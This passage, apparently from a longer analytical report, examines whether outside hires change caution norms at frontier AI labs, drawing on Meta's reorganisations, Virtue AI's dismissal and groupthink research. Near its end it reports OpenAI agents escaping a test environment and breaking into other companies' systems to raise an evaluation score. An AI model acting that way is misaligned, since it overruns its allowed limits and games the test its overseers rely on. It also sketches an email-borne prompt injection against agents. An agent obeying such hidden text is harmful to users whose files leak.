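According to The American Bazaar, most of Meta's senior AI leaders now reported to Wang, and FAIR was to supply ideas for the large training runs. AGI Foundations no longer existed. Capital Brief cites The Information as reporting that Meta expected several outside hires to lead work within TBD Lab, and that it had restructured its AI operations four times in six months. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) reported that in October Meta also moved Vishal Shah, who had run its metaverse work for four years, to lead AI products under Friedman.

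Wang, Friedman and the 11 recruits in the memo made up less than 1 percent of the division. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of 21 percent failed to change a group's convention, but these newcomers didn't need to persuade anyone because they could assign the work and choose the managers. The result resembles what Denison and colleagues call a reverse acquisition, in which the buyer adopts the practices of the people it brought in.

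The October cuts widened the gap between the two groups. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* cites a New York Times report that most of the cuts were at FAIR, while TBD Lab kept hiring. Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). He was writing about decisions in general, but someone who thinks a test needs another week usually has to say so in one of those conversations.

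FAIR and Meta's product teams had often competed for computing power, according to The American Bazaar (2025). TBD Lab trained the largest models after August, so it probably received the largest share, but Meta doesn't seem to have published how it divided the total.

### Departures and disagreements

Some long-serving engineers left within weeks of the new division's launch. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* reports that Bert Maher left for Anthropic after 12 years at Meta. Meta replied that departures are common in an organization of its size. Baron and colleagues' "old guard disenchantment" would predict such exits, but a handful of departures is too few to show that the rate was unusual.

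LeCun's departure is easier to interpret because he explained some of his objections. He had been reporting to Wang, who was 28 and more than 35 years his junior, and left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) quotes him later telling the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but had "no experience with research" and was pursuing a dead end. Those are complaints about expertise and method. LeCun also thought that the AGI safety community exaggerated the dangers, so he was not an ally of the people who had resigned from OpenAI over safety.

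Newcomers left too. Andrew Tulloch, who had come to TBD Lab from Thinking Machines and was reportedly among the best-paid employees in the technology industry, was leaving by September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, found no clear reason, but reported that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. If he had been quitting over the safety of that release, he probably would not have waited for it. Meanwhile, Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that Metz, who had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January, had joined Meta by late August.

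Some of the conflict did concern what Meta should make public. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, which Meta had meant to release openly, and developing a closed model instead. That October, The Information reported that FAIR's researchers now faced an extra review before they could publish, which upset some of them. Either change could be a form of caution, since nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. But companies also keep research private so that rivals can't copy it, which seems the likelier motive for a company trying to catch up. Albergotti also describes the Muse models as open source, so the newcomers didn't end open releases.

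Meta apparently delayed Behemoth because the model wasn't good enough, not because it considered the model dangerous, so the delays are not good evidence of caution. Capital Brief cites a New York Times report that Meta would give up on the model after disappointing tests.

Meta also laid off members of its risk group in 2025 and told them it was automating their work, according to SlashGear. This could have affected how carefully the company reviews its products, but the risk group was outside Wang's division, and the article doesn't connect the layoffs to the new recruits. In 2026, employees across the company were angry about roughly 8,000 layoffs, 7,000 reassignments and a program that recorded their keystrokes, but these grievances extended well beyond the AI labs.

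The disputes over rank, expertise and method are therefore much better documented than any over risk. Caution norms could also have changed without a dispute, if existing staff accepted the new managers' view of when a model was ready. Finding out whether the norms changed would require release records from before and after June 2025.

### Virtue AI's three months at Meta

In June 2026, Meta hired a team whose main business was safety. Virtue AI made security tools for companies that use AI, including automated red teaming (software that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) and guardrails that block dangerous actions while the AI is running. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that the founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo and other members of their team were joining Superintelligence Labs. An internal memo called safe and reliable systems "foundational"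 as Meta shipped AI products to billions of people. Meta did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether this was an acqui-hire, a license-and-hire deal or a lift-out.

Meta had already been a Virtue AI customer, and other companies had also shown interest in buying the startup, according to Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese article published that July. Before accepting, the team discussed whether it would keep its freedom to do research, whether its members could stay together, and what it owed its existing customers. Its main question was whether it could influence Meta's core systems or would be limited to peripheral work. These are sensible questions for anyone who hopes to make a larger company more cautious.

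The attraction was Meta's work on personal agents, which would act for users as well as answer their questions. If an agent can read someone's email and send files, an attacker could hide an instruction in a message, and the agent might follow it and send out private documents. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable, such as reading a file, running a tool and changing a setting. According to Leiphone, Li thinks that a final test before release can't deal with such risks, and that safety has to be part of an agent's design, its permissions and the monitoring of its actions. This kind of caution is demanding because product teams would have to change their daily work instead of waiting for one approval at the end.

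*New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) gives Song's title as vice president of AI research. She and Li reported to Friedman, while Koyejo reported to Fergus at FAIR, so Meta had split the three founders between two units. If the reporting lines of August 2025 still applied, Li and Song were two levels below Wang, despite Song's senior-sounding title.

On October 2, just over three months after the hiring became public, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI recruits go. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn’t work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He added that Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the dismissals, notes that Zuckerberg has argued for letting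 developers, rather than outside regulators, set their own pace.

Stone's explanation could cover several different disagreements. The founders were used to academic research and a small company, and may have disliked Meta's deadlines or management. They may have had less freedom than they expected. Or they may have asked for checks that product managers considered too slow, in which case "work styles" would be a euphemism for a dispute about caution. Leiphone's July article describes what the team hoped for when it joined, but was published too early to explain what went wrong.

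Kim found that early departures are common after such deals, but Meta's decision to part with a whole group this quickly is more unusual. Expertise, a senior title and an existing working relationship were not enough to keep this team at Meta. But this doesn't prove that Meta rejected the team's caution, or that it would have parted with a different safety team too. Meta may have kept some of the tests and routines it learned from Virtue AI, first as a customer and then as an employer.

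Like Li and Song, Wang was a founder whom Meta hired along with colleagues. But Wang could reorganize the company's AI work around his own team within weeks, while Li and Song needed Friedman's support to change how a product team worked. A lab that wants to become more cautious by hiring a team would have to decide whether the new hires can stop a release themselves or only advise someone who can.

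Hiring the team also changed the kind of help it could give. Virtue AI had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute as well as Meta. According to Leiphone, testers inside a company are best placed to find problems throughout development, while outside testers bring an independent view and notice what the company has missed. Meta lost an outside tester when it hired the team, and by October it had lost the inside team as well.

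## Whether outsiders correct groupthink at safety-focused labs

Virtue AI's founders joined Meta hoping to influence its core systems, and Meta let them go about three months later. Recruits who want to correct a safety-focused lab such as Anthropic could run into the same difficulty, because someone who notices an error still has to persuade colleagues who don't see it. The case for outsiders as a corrective has four steps:

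1. The founders of a safety-focused lab share beliefs and social ties.
2. Groups like that tend to miss their own errors.
3. Outsiders notice those errors.
4. The group listens to the outsiders and changes course.

There is little doubt about the shared beliefs and ties. Anthropic's seven founders had worked together at OpenAI, and most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community. The other three steps are much less certain, and nearly all the research on them comes from outside AI.

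### Groupthink since Janis

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term groupthink in 1972 to explain how President Kennedy's able advisers had gone along with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within three days. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. He thought this was most likely when members had similar backgrounds, heard few outside opinions, were under stress, and had a leader who announced a preference early. In such groups, people keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, pressure anyone who objects, and assume that their side is the moral one.

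Janis recommended inviting outside experts to challenge the group. But one of his examples shows that a group can also improve without new members. Many of the people who advised Kennedy on the Bay of Pigs invasion handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 far better after he began to stay away from some meetings and had subgroups work out competing plans.

Later researchers have found only partial support for the theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller reviewed the evidence in 1993 and were unconvinced, partly because so much of it came from case studies of known disasters. The records of a failed decision will probably include a doubt that somebody didn't press, but those of a successful decision may include just as many. James Esser's 1998 review was more favorable and credited the theory with stimulating useful research, but tests of cohesion, which Janis considered the main cause,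 had given inconsistent results. In a 1992 comparison of historical cases, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that faulty procedures predicted the signs of groupthink but cohesion did not.

Familiarity can help groups make decisions. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had three-person groups identify the suspect in a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups in which at least two members already knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew. A launch meeting at a lab is more like the second situation, since the tester, the security engineer and the product manager each know things the others don't. The friendship among Anthropic's founders is therefore not enough to show that they reason badly.

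### Who calls the labs insular

Much of the criticism of Anthropic as insular comes from columnists and reporters. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson wrote in a February 2026 column, excerpted in the englundmacro blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, that concern about existential risk had become "a kind of ideology" at the company, with Dario Amodei as its high priest. Olson was explaining why Anthropic is so efficient, and cited the company's statement that it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. Van den Steen's model would predict such efficiency among people who share beliefs, and the efficiency doesn't show that they make more mistakes.

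Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes a different kind of isolation. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It had also fallen out with the Pentagon, and with the White House over a security vulnerability. But disagreeing with everyone else in an industry isn't evidence of groupthink inside the company, because the rest of the industry might be the group that agrees too quickly.

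Reports from inside Anthropic are more relevant. Janis worried about leaders who signal their views early, and Amodei's fortnightly talks to staff resemble this. The usual reply is that people who trust each other's purposes can argue more freely. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues gives this some support. It found that groups united by commitment to a task tended to make better decisions, while groups united by personal liking tended to make worse ones. Several Anthropic employees also publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticisms while they still worked there. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it has "a lot of debate" internally and considers this a good thing. At both companies, at least some employees seem to voice their doubts.

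However, people who argue about many things can still leave one assumption unquestioned. At Anthropic, that may be the belief Coxon described, that nobody else would act responsibly. Janis lists belief in the group's own superior morality as a symptom of groupthink. Coxon's example could still be correct, but a lab can't easily test it, because that would mean letting a rival lead and seeing what happened.

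### The early decision to scale

Early safety researchers' decision to build much larger language models quickly may be the best candidate for an error they shared. Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei argued in 2019 that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when doctoral students at the best American universities considered ten chips a luxury. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more measured and predictable, but Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported Amodei. The finished model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2.

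Critics within the AI safety movement argue that Amodei's group sped up the technology it feared. In January 2020, most of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on how a model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, which in effect showed competitors what to try. By Hao's account, GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta asked for the same.

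Amodei's defenders can reply that somebody else would soon have built a huge model. Hao disagrees, and points out that no other company or investor spent comparable sums until ChatGPT succeeded. But OpenAI's other leaders also wanted a huge model, Brockman to raise the company's profile and Altman to make the biggest possible bet, so OpenAI might have built one without Amodei, though perhaps later. Whether the decision was an error also depends on how valuable it is to have people who worry about AI's risks working at the frontier, and the two sides disagree strongly about that.

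The episode supports the third step of the argument better than the fourth. Some people outside Amodei's circle favored a slower approach, though for scientific reasons as much as for safety, and they lost. The episode also complicates the claim that newcomers dilute the founders' caution. The most safety-minded people at the lab were among those pushing hardest to go ahead when the question was how fast to build, rather than when to release.

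### March's simulated organization

A simulation by the organizational theorist James March shows how outsiders could help even if they know less than the people they join. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March modeled an organization of 50 people trying to understand a world with 30 features, each with a true value of 1 or −1. For each feature, every person either believes the value is 1 or −1 or has no opinion, recorded as 0. The organization also has a code, the beliefs built into its norms, rules and procedures, which starts at 0 for every feature. At a lab, the code might include the belief that a certain test reliably catches dangerous models.

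Two things happen in each round:

- People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p₁, the speed of socialization.
- The code learns from people who are right about more features than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a feature, it adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵈ. Here p₂ is the code's speed of learning, and d is the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

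For example, if four of the better-informed people disagree with the code and one agrees, d is 3. With p₂ at 0.5, the chance that the code changes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. People in the model never learn directly from each other or from the world. If nobody joins or leaves, everyone eventually shares every belief in the code, including the mistaken ones, and learning stops.

Fast socialization makes that moment come sooner. Suppose one employee correctly believes that the test is unreliable, while the code treats it as reliable. If p₁ is 0.9 and the code doesn't change, the chance that the employee still holds the correct belief after three rounds is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 0.9³, or 73 percent. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, so slow learners leave more time for their correct beliefs to enter the code. March found that an organization's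 knowledge ended up highest when its people learned slowly and its code learned quickly.

A mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) also did better than a uniform group with the same average. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained more from it, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly. Similarly, an engineer who keeps asking why the lab trusts its test may help everyone else and still get a poor performance review.

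March then let people leave and replaced each with a recruit who had random beliefs. Turnover made the code worse when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount improved it when socialization was fast, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The code already contained most of what the veterans knew, while a few recruits happened to be right where it was wrong.

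Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each feature a 2 percent chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose and then fell to chance, because everyone agreed on beliefs that were increasingly out of date. When people had a 10 percent chance of being replaced each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. A later extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a low level of turnover helps and offsets overly strong socialization.

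Protecting a lab's culture can make its mistakes harder to correct. In the earlier example of a lab that doubles every year, the lab kept its caution if newcomers quickly absorbed the norm. In March's model, the same quick absorption prevents the lab from finding out that part of the norm is wrong. March also notes that turnover helps much less if recruits' beliefs already resemble the code, and Anthropic's culture interview tries to select such recruits. A lab could screen applicants for honesty and concern about harm while hiring people who disagree about where the harm will come from, but interviewers may find it hard to distinguish that disagreement from a lack of concern.

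The model assumes that its code copies only people who are right more often than the code is, and no lab can rely on that. A lab finds out within weeks whose software works and whose product sells, but it may never find out who was right about a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it promotes people whose launches succeed and then adopts their views on risk, turnover could replace a correct belief with a false one.

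### What happens when an outsider joins a group

In an experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, published in 2009, fraternity and sorority members tried to solve a murder mystery. Three members of one house discussed the case for five minutes before a fourth person joined them, either from the same house or from another. *Diverse Teams Feel Less Comfortable — and That's Why They Perform Better* (Rock, Grant and Grey, 2016) reports that when none of the original three already knew the answer, 60 percent of groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect, compared with 29 percent of groups joined by someone from their own house. But the groups with outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone worse.

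The outsiders achieved this by changing how the original members behaved, not by spotting errors. Phillips explained in Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) that the outsiders brought no special information and asked no tougher questions. An original member who agreed with the outsider felt awkward about siding against friends and so explained their reasoning more carefully, and the others worked harder to settle the disagreement. One of the article's examples of such an outsider is an employee of a newly acquired company who joins a team from the buyer.

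If this carries over to labs, an acqui-hire could improve a decision even if the newcomers never notice a mistake. But Silicon Canals points out that every group in the experiment received a newcomer, so the experiment compares two kinds of newcomer and can't show that having one is better than having none. A field experiment in schools did include teams without newcomers, and it found that teams with new staff reflected more on their work, whether or not the recruits shared the existing staff's educational background. The existing staff rated recruits from a different background as less competent and cooperative, although those recruits performed just as well.

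A newcomer who has essential information may struggle to get it across. Silicon Canals reports on a 2026 experiment by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues with 370 three-person teams. In each team, two people chatted online for five minutes while the third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. All three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot job. The notes everyone saw made the best applicant look like the worst, and one person had extra information that corrected this. The best applicant was chosen by 28.7 percent of teams when that person was one of the original pair, compared with 15 percent when that person was the newcomer.

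The researchers also told participants, at random, that they had scored high or low on a fake test of insight into people. Teams chose correctly 23.5 percent of the time when the informed person had been told they scored high and 16 percent when told they scored low, a difference that may be due to chance. Phlegar and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and strangers typing for ten minutes are a poor model of colleagues who work together for months. But Floor Rink and colleagues reviewed 50 years of research and also concluded that groups seldom make much use of what newcomers know. A lab that hires a specialist for their knowledge may therefore get more careful discussion among its existing staff but little of that knowledge.

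In a 2004 experiment by Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine, teams of three monitored simulated aircraft. A newcomer working for the researchers then replaced one member and suggested a different strategy. Teams were more likely to accept the suggestion if they had been assigned their original strategy rather than choosing it, and if they had just failed. Anthropic's founders chose their own strategy and have had more commercial success than they ever expected, so they should be especially hard for a recruit to persuade.

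Newcomers who criticize a group get a worse reception than those who only make suggestions about a task. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found in 2007 that people resisted criticism of their workplace, profession or online community more when it came from a newcomer than from a longtime member, mainly because they thought the newcomer cared less about the group. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, an earlier set of experiments, found that Australians were more defensive when foreigners criticized Australia than when other Australians did, however much experience of the country the foreigners had. This suggests that a new hire with 20 years in nuclear safety may not get a fair hearing for criticism of a lab if colleagues doubt that the new hire cares about the lab.

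Hornsey and colleagues also found that newcomers met less resistance when they distanced themselves from their former group. Fidji Simo distanced herself from Meta when she first addressed OpenAI's staff, with mixed success. Hayashi (2023), however, found that a new perspective influenced the majority more when it came from a newcomer. In that study, *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, 231 psychology students solved problems with chatbots that played the other group members.

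Experiments like these usually put one newcomer in an established majority. At Anthropic, recent recruits greatly outnumber earlier staff, so the outsider on many launch teams may be a safety researcher who joined in 2021. If Phillips was right, that researcher's presence could make a group of former Google engineers think harder, though they might still ignore what the researcher knows if Phlegar was right.

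### Missing knowledge and a different tolerance for risk

An outsider can bring knowledge that a lab lacks, or only a different view of how much risk is acceptable. Rock and colleagues write that diverse teams tend to have destructive conflicts when their members differ in values rather than ideas. Knowledge is easier to absorb because the lab can check it. Specialists from several fields might each ask something that a group of AI researchers had not considered:

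| Background | A question this person might ask | How the lab could check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | How many employees can copy the model's files? | Read the access records |
| Aviation | Does the shutdown system depend on a single monitor? | Switch off the monitor and see what happens |
| Nuclear safety | Could one fault disable two safeguards that are supposed to be independent? | Trace what the safeguards have in common |
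| Medicine | Which test result would stop the launch, and did anyone write it down before the test began? | Look at the test plan |

When a newly hired product manager says that a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm is acceptable, that is a value judgment, which the lab can't settle by checking facts. The founders might still learn something from the argument, especially if they have never had to defend a stricter limit. They might also find that they could drop a slow test because it has never affected a decision. But if both sides agree on the odds and the harm, the lab has to choose between their values, and calling the newcomer's view a correction assumes that the founders' view was wrong.

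An outsider can be an expert on one risk and dismissive of another, like a security engineer who knows how to protect a model from thieves but thinks that fears of AI escaping human control are silly. The lab should take the engineer's advice about theft without giving the engineer any special authority on loss of control.

No published account seems to describe a recruit from aviation, nuclear power or medicine changing a frontier lab's decision about a release. Such cases may exist, since labs rarely announce launches they decided against. Labs have borrowed ideas from other fields, however. Anthropic loosely modeled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which suggests that a lab can sometimes learn from another profession by reading about it. The closest example of a recruit's experience making a product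 more careful is Simo's work on parental controls at OpenAI, which concerned users' welfare rather than whether to release a model.

There is also no clear public case of a recruit overturning a particular safety decision because they were more willing to take risks. Newcomers at Meta and OpenAI gained authority over staff, products and targets, which would let them affect such decisions, but no release records show that they did.

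Outsiders with power over a lab have had more obvious effects. When the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that forced the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' article on Anthropic's isolation. The episode shows that the government could overrule Anthropic's judgment, though not which of them was right about the vulnerability.

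An accident can also change a lab's behavior faster than a colleague can. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. He later said the industry might have to slow development to give society time to prepare. Choi and Levine's result suggests that a lab is most likely to accept a newcomer's proposal in the weeks after such a failure.

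### Caution among newer and older staff

The idea that outsiders correct an overly cautious founding group and the idea that they weaken a properly cautious one both assume that caution depends on when people joined. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324.

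The signers included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but early staff of OpenAI and Anthropic can't account for most of the 1,324 names. The two labs together had about 460 employees in early 2023, roughly a third of that number. Veterans of Google and Meta could make up much of the rest, however, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by joining date. Researchers could produce one by matching the signers' names to their LinkedIn profiles, then compare the signers with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign.

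Signing was also fairly easy. The statement asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now, and some of the signers' own bosses supported it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Even so, most employees didn't sign. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 9,000 employees that summer, and fewer than one in six of them signed, even if every signer worked at one of the two companies. Coxon's resignation after four months is better evidence that a newcomer can be very cautious, because it cost him his Anthropic shares, but he is only one person.

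Curi describes staff who have more influence than a petition gives them. After researchers at OpenAI openly criticized a political group that supports the AI industry, Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a separate protest, in which nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI.

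These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, as the huge pay offers of 2025 showed. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Someone hired with such an offer in 2025 may have more say than an administrator who joined in 2016. But the scarcest researchers could lose this influence if AI took over more of their work, or could use it to push for less caution if they became less worried about AI.

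It isn't clear how much the researchers influenced these decisions. Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to recent safety incidents, and OpenAI attributes its policies to what it sees in its own technology. The known results concern donations, laws and military contracts, not decisions to delay a model. Agreement among a thousand employees also doesn't prove that they are right. Many of them have worked together, moved between the same few labs and read the same forums, so they could be as prone to groupthink as any founding team.

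OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, the day before Curi's article appeared, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe, while Curi presented the firings as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate. Their colleagues may not know which account is correct, and a recent recruit with unvested shares and no reputation in the field has more reason to keep quiet than a famous researcher does.
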